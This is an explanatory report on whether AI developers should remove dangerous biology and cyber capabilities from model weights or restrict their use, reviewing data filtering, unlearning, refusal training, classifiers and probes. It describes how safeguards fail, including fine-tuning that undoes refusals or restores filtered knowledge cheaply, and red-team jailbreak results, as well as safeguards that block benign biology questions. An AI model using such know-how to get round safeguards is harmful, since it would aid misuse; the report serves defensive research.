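# Removing a Capability from an AI Model's Weights or Restricting Its Use: How to Choose

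## What a model can do, what it tends to do, and where either can be stopped

An AI developer whose model can do something dangerous has two broad options: capability removal, which eliminates the ability from the model, and use restriction, which leaves it there but limits who may use it, for what and when. The question comes up most often in biology and cybersecurity, where much knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, the material on pathogens that lets a model assist with vaccine development can also let it assist someone who wants a deadlier virus. Removal can take away useful abilities along with the dangerous one, and a determined user may get around a restriction. The choice depends on how severe the harm is, whether one failure is enough to cause it, whether the developer can undo a release, how users get access to the model, and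 whether the dangerous ability can be separated from the useful ones.

### What the weights hold

A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection between units. An algorithm sets the weights during training. The model produces an output, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over an enormous number of examples. The model's knowledge and abilities end up spread across the weights, so a developer cannot look up the passage on a given disease and delete it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further.

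Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse harmful ones. In post-training, developers teach it to do both by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding the outputs that human raters, or another AI model applying written principles, prefer.

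*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Skill depends less on pretraining, because post-training can add abilities as well as shape behavior. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A developer who keeps a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data therefore still has to check what the model learns in later stages.

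### Knowledge, skill, capability and propensity

A model might know how a certain pathogen spreads from one animal to another. It might also have the skill to plan an experiment, including choosing the controls, ordering the steps and working out why the first attempt failed. That skill would be just as useful in a study of soil bacteria. A capability is what the model can do when someone tries hard to get it to, whether or not it normally does so. In this case, the knowledge and skill together might give the model the capability to guide an untrained person through work that used to need a trained virologist. If the model declines when a user asks for that guidance, declining is a propensity, meaning something it tends to do unprompted or when a user asks in the ordinary way.

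A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still be able to use that knowledge when it is supplied. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data with text on dual-use biology filtered out. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the subject, but they could use the relevant information when the researchers put it in the prompt. Anyone who supplies the missing facts, or connects the model to a search tool that finds them, therefore gets part of the capability back.

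The difference between capability and propensity matters most in testing. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code through which companies can comply with the EU's AI Act, lists the two separately. The capabilities include offensive hacking and help with weapons, while the propensities include discriminatory bias, a tendency to make things up, and acting without reasonable regard to the law. Companies that sign the code agree to test for capabilities with at least as much skill as a plausible attacker would have, which can mean training the model further. They also agree to give their testers suitable access, including, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A tester who only asked the finished product questions would mostly be measuring its propensity to refuse.

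Developers correct most propensities in post-training. The European Commission also suggests filtering training data to prevent them, for example by removing material that might teach a model to give a false account of its own reasoning. However, Casper and colleagues conclude from their review of the research that filtering for relatively simple propensities such as toxicity does not protect a model durably, although filtering out a whole field of science can.

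### One harmful request on a hosted model

A hosted model stays on its developer's or a cloud provider's machines, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. If a user asks such a model for help making a pathogen spread more easily, the developer can block that help at six points. At three of them, the developer has made its decisions before the user types the request.

The earliest place to intervene is the training data. In data filtering, the developer removes documents on the subject before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues kept any document that contained fewer than two terms from a keyword list. They removed the rest or, in a less strict variant, passed them to a small AI classifier that separated dangerous documents from ordinary biology. If filtering has worked, clever wording doesn't help the user, because the model contains little information on the subject.

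A developer can still change a model's weights after training. Unlearning is further training meant to erase something the model has already learned. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report on current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, classes unlearning as exploratory because a modest amount of further training on a small dataset may bring the erased material back.

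The developer has also trained the model to refuse requests of this sort by showing it many examples in post-training, each paired with the answer it should give. The model now tends to decline, but users can sometimes get past a refusal by rephrasing the request or breaking it into steps that look harmless individually.

The remaining points apply only when a request arrives. An input classifier, which is a separate program or a second AI model set to recognise dangerous subjects, scores the request. The developer decides what happens if the score is high. For example, the AI company Anthropic says the biology safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 hand such requests to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so cannot give a malicious user as much help. Even a restriction on use can therefore depend on one model's weights containing less capability than another's. If the original model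 does answer, an output classifier can check the text as the model produces it and cut it off partway.

The last stage is account review, in which staff look at conversations that the classifiers have flagged. Microsoft, for example, has authorised employees to do this on its Azure OpenAI service when the automatic system is not confident enough. With stored records, reviewers can notice patterns that no check on a single message would catch, such as one customer collecting a forbidden procedure in pieces over several weeks. They can end the service for that customer or, in severe cases, go to the police. But human review is slow, so the user may already have the answer by the time reviewers act.

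Developers now rely heavily on the later points for their most capable hosted models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra goes further in acknowledging what the weights can do. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it broadly, with strengthened protections. Before the launch, OpenAI had announced that the most advanced cybersecurity work would at first be open only to a group of testers. This is a form of trusted access, in which vetted users get capabilities that the general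 public does not.

### The same request on a downloaded copy

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. If the same person downloads such a model, runs it on a private computer and types the same request, only some of the six points are still present.

| Point | On a downloaded copy | Latest time to put it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Still works, as far as filtering kept the capability out | Before training on that data |
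| Weights (unlearning) | Still works, as far as the erasure lasts | Before the weights go out; at any time on a hosted model |
| Trained refusal | Present at first, but the user can train it away | Before the weights go out; at any time on a hosted model |
| Input and output classifiers | Run only if the user chooses to run them | At any time on a hosted model |
| Account review | Gone, since there is no account | At any time on a hosted model |

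Developers can publish classifiers together with the weights, which helps honest businesses. But the classifiers offer no protection against malicious users because, as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone with the model can trivially switch them off.

Trained refusal is hard to classify. Post-training writes it into the weights, so it stays with the model when someone downloads it, and it will block casual requests. But the capability is still there. The Frontier Model Forum describes current safety training as changing surface behaviour without altering what the model can do underneath, and cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were sometimes enough to undo it. The rest of this report therefore counts refusal training as a policy-layer restriction, meaning any measure that leaves the capability in the weights and limits its use, even though refusal training itself changes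 the weights. Classifiers, monitoring, bans and access rules are also policy-layer restrictions.

Removal, by contrast, makes a capability absent from the weights, so that restoring it takes about as much data, computing power and skill as teaching it to a model that never had it. These requirements are the capability's recovery cost. The Frontier Model Forum sorts methods by aim, so it groups data filtering and unlearning together as ways of limiting capability. Sorting by result is stricter, because unlearning that a user can reverse in an afternoon counts as restriction rather than removal. Casper and colleagues hold that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can aim only to make that training onerous.

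Some models don't fit neatly into the table's hosted and downloaded categories. A company that builds a product on an open-weight model can install classifiers and review accounts. Its customers are then subject to all six points, although the original developer doesn't control the last three. Anyone who steals a hosted model's weights has a downloaded copy that the developer never prepared for release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind as of December 2025, but they doubt that current security would stop the best-resourced attackers.

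### Who chooses, and when

The developer makes the main choice because it controls the training data and the original weights. A customer that builds on a hosted model can add restrictions, such as a narrower set of permitted users, but it cannot change what the model learned in pretraining. Regulators have so far specified the result more than the method. Under the code of practice, the European Commission expects mitigations that suit the way the company distributes the model and that withstand both jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat the safeguards) and further training. The code lists filtering, refusals, monitoring and staged access only as examples. It does require the company to judge the risk acceptable before putting the model on the market, and to withhold or restrict the model until it can.

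To remove a capability by filtering training data, a developer has to decide before training, and so before anyone can test whether the model would have turned out dangerous. Company safety frameworks mostly work in the opposite order. As the Frontier Model Forum describes them, a developer first assesses what a model can do, then applies mitigations if the result is above some threshold. By then it is too late to filter that model's training data. The developer can try unlearning, add restrictions, or train again from the start, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Failed filtering can also be expensive because, as Casper and colleagues note, the failure may show only at the end of a long training run.

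A developer who wants to keep the option of removal therefore has to forecast risk. Some developers already use risk forecasts to plan when their mitigations must be ready, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and the European Commission asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model that poses a higher level of risk than any of their existing ones. A company could use such an estimate to start filtering training data one or two models before it expects a dangerous one. If the estimate is wrong, the company may filter too late, or remove useful knowledge of biology from its models unnecessarily.

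If a developer's forecast turns out to be wrong, a restriction is easier to correct than a removal. On a hosted model, the developer can add a classifier after launch, tighten it when users find a way around it, and loosen it when it blocks too many students and doctors. That is a fair reason to put off deciding whether to remove the capability while the model stays hosted. Waiting doesn't help with open weights, because the developer can't patch or recall a copy once someone has downloaded it.

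## What it takes for a capability to be absent from the weights

Because a developer can't recall published weights, it has to find out before release whether a dangerous capability is gone. The simplest check is to ask the model dangerous questions and see whether it answers. A stricter check is to give it a multiple-choice exam on the subject and see whether it scores better than chance. A model can pass both checks and still have the capability. A better test is whether restoring the capability is as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it.

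### Why silence and low scores prove little

In *Position*, a paper on how researchers use the word "unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that an unlearned model should be compared with one retrained from scratch without the data in question. By that standard, a very low score can be a bad sign. A model that had never seen a set of documents would still get some questions about them partly right, whereas a model trained to refuse everything on the subject would get none right. In their example, a model trained without permission on worked solutions to mathematics problems might, after unlearning, fail every problem in that collection and still be better at mathematics because it had trained on the solutions. They also cite research in which supposedly forgotten material came back when someone reworded the question, asked it in another language or compressed the weights.

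Exam scores can also mislead. Several of the studies below use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Its questions test knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that is close to dangerous knowledge but not itself dangerous. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

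A score near chance can make a capability look absent when it isn't. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) applied a leading unlearning method to models that had learned medicine and compared them with models that had seen little medical text. Before further training, the unlearned models were much worse at predicting medical text. Yet the largest unlearned model needed less further training than its counterpart to catch up with an ordinary model.

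To measure how much training it takes to recover a capability, researchers try to recover it themselves, as an attacker would. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and check at intervals how much it has learned. Careful researchers try several settings and use the fastest recovery as their measurement. This is still only an upper limit on the training needed, since someone else may find a method that needs less.

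Comparing a model with one that never had the capability shows whether the capability is absent, but not how much protection its absence gives, because some subjects are easy to teach to any model with broad general knowledge. The protection depends on how much data, money and skill it would take to teach the model the capability, and on who the developer is trying to stop.

### Why unlearning usually hides a capability

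Most unlearning methods start from two sets of examples, one of material the model should lose and one of material it should keep. Gradient difference adjusts the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted material and stays good at predicting the rest. Maximum entropy trains the model to treat every possible next word as equally likely when the unwanted subject comes up. Representation misdirection, which Rathi and Radford tested, pushes the model's internal signals on that subject in a random direction. All of these methods change how the model responds to the examples without measuring whether the information has left the weights, so a small adjustment that diverts the response can be enough to meet the training objective.

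Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what happens when unlearning makes a model behave as if it had never learned something. They trained a small language model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. This was an unusually favourable case, because a developer doing real unlearning doesn't have a never-exposed model to imitate. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. They found the same with models meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Because the models had behaved almost identically before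 fine-tuning, asking them questions would not have revealed this difference.

Suppression can also fail without an attack. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, another method that scrambles a model's internal signals on an unwanted subject. The protection quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. A hospital or law firm that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents might therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

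### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Lee and colleagues also made unlearning last longer through distillation, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. After unlearning, the teacher's outputs no longer display the unwanted capability, so a student that starts from random weights has little to learn it from. In the language and arithmetic experiments, these students relearned the lost subject far more slowly than their teachers did, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

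The drawback is the cost of training a whole new model. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues developed a method called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it and then repairs the damage by distillation. They calculate the damaged weights like this:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. Nothing changes when α is 0, and the student starts from scratch when both numbers are 1. Higher values of α made the capability harder to restore but increased the computing needed for the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as perfect filtering and used 60–80% of the computing needed to retrain. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires judging every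 document.

UNDO did less well on a realistic task. Lee and colleagues used it to remove the knowledge that WMDP tests from Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model with two billion weights. The knowledge became harder to restore, but the model's score on a broad exam of general knowledge fell by nearly 5%, and some existing methods had a similar trade-off. They suspect that they repaired the model too little, because the text they used amounted to only 0.015% of its original training data. Nobody has yet shown whether a full repair would improve this result.

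A developer who discovers a dangerous capability after training could use UNDO as a middle option between a quick unlearning run and retraining from scratch. It would still be expensive for a leading model. It makes the most sense for companies that already distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones, since they could unlearn the capability before distilling at little extra cost.

### Keeping the subject out of the training data

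A model that was never trained on a subject has no knowledge of it to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al.), the most detailed public test of this, filtered dual-use biology out of the training data and then tried to teach the model the missing material.

The researchers used a language model to extract a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on topics close to biological weapons. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of those terms and were kept without further checks. To judge the rest, the researchers trained a small classifier on some 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier would keep, for example, a notice telling people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens, even though "pathogens" is on the list. Running it took 0.83% as much computing as training the model whose data was being filtered.

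The researchers trained each model, which had 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion formed a final stage of higher-quality and more specialised texts. The stricter version of the filter used only the keyword list, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage and 9.4% from the final stage. The milder version also used the classifier in the final stage, which lowered the share removed there to about 5%. The researchers replaced the removed documents with other text so that every model trained on the same amount, and they compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one.

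The filtered models scored at chance on the biology questions when they couldn't compare the options, and the researchers saw no decline in general knowledge, reading or common sense. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, adjusting the weights about 10,000 times. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had defeated circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' biology knowledge.

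O'Brien and colleagues doubt that this is enough. The fine-tuning text was less than 0.1% of the amount used to train the models. They point out that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the data may be the real obstacle. Creating WMDP and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000, and that material is fairly harmless. They estimate that collecting good text on something truly dangerous might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. But they say researchers don't yet know how good the text would have to be. If a rough set of papers from the internet were enough, the obstacle would mostly disappear.

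An attacker can also skip the fine-tuning and put the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They note that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. That is a fair reply for questions answered in a single abstract, but it is weaker for a model that can search for dozens of papers and combine them into a plan.

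A product built around a filtered model can also have access to information that the model's weights lack. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, that a search index, a cache or an agent's stored memory can hold such information. Testing the model alone therefore can't establish that the whole system has lost a capability.

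### Weaker and stronger filters

Anthropic's own filtering experiment had a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reported that the model's performance on WMDP fell by 33%. The unfiltered model had answered 33.7% of questions correctly and the filtered one answered 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the researchers counted only the part above that:

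(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filtered model kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, so the capability was not absent. The advantage was small to begin with, so it is hard to know what the same filter would do to a model with real expertise. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics or ordinary chemistry and biology. They did not test how easily fine-tuning would restore what the filter had removed.

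Chen and colleagues also found that a good classifier doesn't guarantee a good filter. Of their six types of classifier, the best at recognising dangerous documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions. But when they used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting language model did slightly better on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that the sample documents, which an AI model had written, were too unlike real training data. A developer who wants to know whether a filter works has to train a model on the filtered data and test it.

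Rathi and Radford made the filter more precise by applying it to individual tokens instead of whole documents. A dangerous passage often sits inside a harmless document, so a filter that works on whole documents either misses the passage or throws out the harmless text too. In one version, the model could read the filtered tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a blank. Their models were too small to show dangerous skills, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to keep knowledge of biology.

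The largest model tested had 1.8 billion weights. With blanks in place of the medical tokens in its training text, it predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology, and as well as them on other subjects. Restoring the medical capability took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after unlearning.

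A model that lacks dangerous knowledge might also be unable to recognise dangerous questions, and so be harder to train to refuse them. Rathi and Radford found no sign of this problem in the models with blanks, which learned to refuse medical questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered model. The model filtered by document did have this problem, and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

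### Restoring a protein model for 80 dollars

In October 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere published a much less encouraging result for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, but a malicious user might use one to help design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually release the models with open weights, and their usual safeguard has been to filter the pretraining data.

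Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left them about as good at tasks involving other proteins, and the gap was wider in larger models. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. Models of every size caught up with their unfiltered counterparts within 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the amount used in the original training. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79.

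Performance on the proteins a developer would worry about most was among the easiest to restore. In the model with 650 million weights, performance on the most concerning pathogens took less than half as much computing to restore as performance on unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. Performance on influenza A had returned by the researchers' first check.

The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, partly restored the missing capabilities by fine-tuning the model on viral data. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't show how much of the lost capability they had recovered. The AI company Scale reports from a joint project with Princeton and others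 that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's inner layers despite the filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. This can happen if the remaining data includes related organisms whose genomes share some of the same patterns.

### Why the results differ

In both *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study, the capability was largely absent from the model, and anyone with the right data could teach it cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars. Computing costs were similar in the two studies, although *Deep Ignorance* is usually cited as evidence that filtering is durable and the protein study as evidence that it isn't.

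| Subject removed | Largest model | Availability of the data needed to restore it | Fine-tuning used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology texts | 6.9 billion weights | Registered researchers can request a harmless substitute; dangerous text is harder to collect | Up to 305 million tokens |
| Texts on weapons of mass destruction | Not stated | Varies | None |
| Medical texts | 1.8 billion weights | Public | 13 times as much text as after unlearning |
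| Viral proteins | 3 billion weights | Mostly public | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |

The main difference is who can get the data. Most of the viral sequences are in public databases, and Maiwald and colleagues do not count the work of finding them in their estimate. O'Brien and colleagues also had their fine-tuning texts ready, but argue that a real attacker would have to collect their own. Filtering therefore protects better when the removed material is scarce, secret or scattered. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them when the material is public and well organised. GovAI adds that AI agents can help people remove the safeguards from biological models. This lowers the skill needed to recover a capability, which researchers seldom measure.

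Whether a capability stays absent also depends on the type of model. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing one family of viruses from a protein model's training data mostly affected its performance on that family, which suggests that such a model can't easily infer one family from the others. They take this as a reason to control access to data on the most dangerous viruses. A language model has more ways to fill such a gap, because textbooks, news reports and papers on neighbouring subjects overlap, and a user can explain the missing facts in the prompt.

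The studies measured how well models answered exam questions, predicted medical text or predicted protein properties, but none measured the ability to cause harm. They also counted a capability as restored when the filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one of the same size, and those unfiltered models were weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model once it passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions. An attacker who spends 50 dollars therefore gets back a model with mediocre knowledge of biology. The same filter on a much stronger model would leave a larger gap, but that model's greater general skill would also help close it.

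The experiments don't settle which of these effects is larger. Rathi and Radford, in their medical experiments, and Maiwald and colleagues, in their protein experiments, found that filtering weakens the unwanted capability more in larger models. But to restore the capability, larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training in the medical experiments, and more in the protein experiments. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model size on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

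The protein results do show a rising cost in dollars. Restoring the capability took three to six times as much computing in the model with 3 billion weights as in the one with 650 million. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But if it rose only in proportion to size, restoring the capability in a model a hundred times larger would still cost less than $10,000, which would deter a curious teenager but not a well-funded group. These projections also extrapolate a long way from a few small models, each of which the researchers trained only once.

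### Making a capability harder to learn than to leave out

If an absent capability takes little training to add, a developer might try to make the model slow to learn that one subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by mixing false biology into the training data. The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly, but they often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject, perhaps by making the models more familiar with biology in general.

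Pushing the model away from the subject during training has worked better than filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered data and periodically adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a billion-weight model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also makes the model worse at predicting text on subjects it is meant to retain, but this trade-off improved as the models grew.

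Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, tried to achieve something similar after training. They first found that ordinary unlearning couldn't stop a model from learning facts it had never seen. With representation misdirection, for example, a measure of how much of the facts they could extract rose from 0.03 to 0.26 after fine-tuning. They argue that unlearning lowers the current chance of a certain answer but leaves open the routes through which further training changes the weights. Their method finds the parts of the network that respond most to the forbidden subject and pushes them into a range where training signals barely get through. It resisted fine-tuning better than the unlearning methods they tested.

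Both methods aim to make a capability harder to restore than to teach to a model that never learned the subject. They are recent, so attackers have had little time to look for ways around them. Earlier protections of this kind have often looked strong until someone tried a different attack. If either method withstands new attacks, it could give developers useful protection even for subjects with public data.

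### What developers disclose

Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. *Deep Ignorance* used models with 6.9 billion weights, which O'Brien and colleagues say couldn't compete with other open models of similar size. A company that filters the training data for a leading model could provide better evidence if it published what it did.

Companies have published little about how they filter training data. Several developers, including those of the open-weight models Llama 3 and Gemma 3, report doing some filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no leading developer had explained precisely what it removed, how much, by what method or with what result, and they make the same complaint about the documentation for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a page of online comments, O'Brien writes that he has seen little about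 filtering from the developers of open models. Developers of biological models have been more specific. Evo 2's developers named the group of viruses they excluded, and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, measured how much worse it became at predicting mutations in viral proteins.

To show that a capability is absent, a developer would have to compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one and report how much fine-tuning it took to restore the capability. The comparison could use smaller versions of the model, since training a leading one twice would be too expensive. If a company says only that it filtered its data, the model could have none of the knowledge the company tried to remove or, as in Anthropic's experiment, two-thirds of it.

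## What restrictions achieve when the capability stays in the weights

Developers publish far more test results for their restrictions than for their data filters. Any restriction can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one. Making it stricter usually reduces the first error and increases the second, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

### Trained refusals

A trained refusal needs no extra program. It comes from the processing the model already does on the conversation, so it adds no delay and almost no computing. It can depend on the whole conversation, but not on the user's other conversations unless the developer supplies them.

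Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1's refusals with the model's other safeguards switched off, using prompts in seven languages that covered 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. Through the API, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and failed on about one in 19. In Anthropic's app, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation) raised the rate to 99.53%, or about one failure in 210. The model refused none of the harmless requests through the API and 0.34% in the app. The grading was strict, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail.

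Refusals are less reliable in long conversations. When a simulated user tried over several turns to steer the model towards harm to children, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 84% of conversations through the interface and 100% of those in the app. Reviewers noticed that it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to stop. When OpenAI tested attempts to defeat its cybersecurity safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests than Sol, according to OpenAI, so better training can reduce both missed attacks and needless refusals. But 8.5% of the attacks got past the refusals, which is why OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring.

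### Classifiers that read the conversation

Input and output classifiers add a second check that doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. An early version from Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and needed 23.7% more computing than the model alone.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the old pair of classifiers with one that reads both the question and the answer, because an answer can look harmless without the question. The new classifier rechecks the answer as the model writes it. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but the new classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair. The researchers then put a check that needs less computing in front of it, which reads everything and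 passes on whatever looks suspicious. This first check can raise many false alarms because it doesn't block anything itself. In the final version, it passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system uses 3.5% as much computing as the old pair.

The researchers ran this version for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its decisions. It would have refused 0.05% of requests. They compare this with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so little of the fall is due to the new design. Some of the requests counted in these figures were presumably harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals is lower.

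Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, worked on more than five of the questions, and none worked on all eight. This result doesn't show that this version of the protected model is stronger than the previous one, because the same number of attempts at the previous version's failure rate would have produced only one or two successes. Experts outside the testing programme found universal attacks on that earlier version with substantial effort.

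An attacker who gets past a classifier may get worse answers from the model. Cunningham and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions under two known attacks. It fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They expect attackers to find methods that reduce the quality of answers less.

### Classifiers that read the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces numbers called activations. A probe is a very small classifier trained to recognise a subject, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, from these activations. The model computes them anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

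Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that screen requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for offensive hacking. They compared the probes with language models that they had instructed to classify the same requests, at more than 10,000 times the cost. These are the error rates for the probe they chose and for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier:

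| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged an ordinary coding request | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged a legitimate security question | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Missed a short attack request | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed an attack request spread over several turns | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed an attack request that an AI model had disguised | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Even at the lowest of these rates, nearly all flagged requests would be innocent if attacks were rare. Given a million ordinary coding requests and 100 short attack requests, the probe would flag about 7,000 ordinary requests and 91 attacks. A probe therefore works better as a first screen than as the final check. When Kramár and colleagues passed the least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probe and Gemini together made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide.

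The results also depend on which errors the developer most wants to avoid. Kramár and colleagues set the probe's threshold by counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A developer worried about a pandemic would probably choose the opposite weighting. They also acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. Google now uses such probes in its public products.

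### What a wide safety margin costs

Anthropic chose much stricter settings for Fable 5 in both cybersecurity and biology. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups by how much they help attackers compared with defenders. It blocks the most dangerous group, which includes ransomware, and also high-risk dual-use work such as penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to break into its systems. It also blocks a large share of low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, because a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

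Anthropic reported that at launch these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they blocked almost all questions about biology. Handing a question to a weaker model is less frustrating for users than refusing it, but the answer can still be worse. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests that triggered the safeguards. Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%. On a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for those that went to the weaker model, though the two groups of tasks may not have been equally hard.

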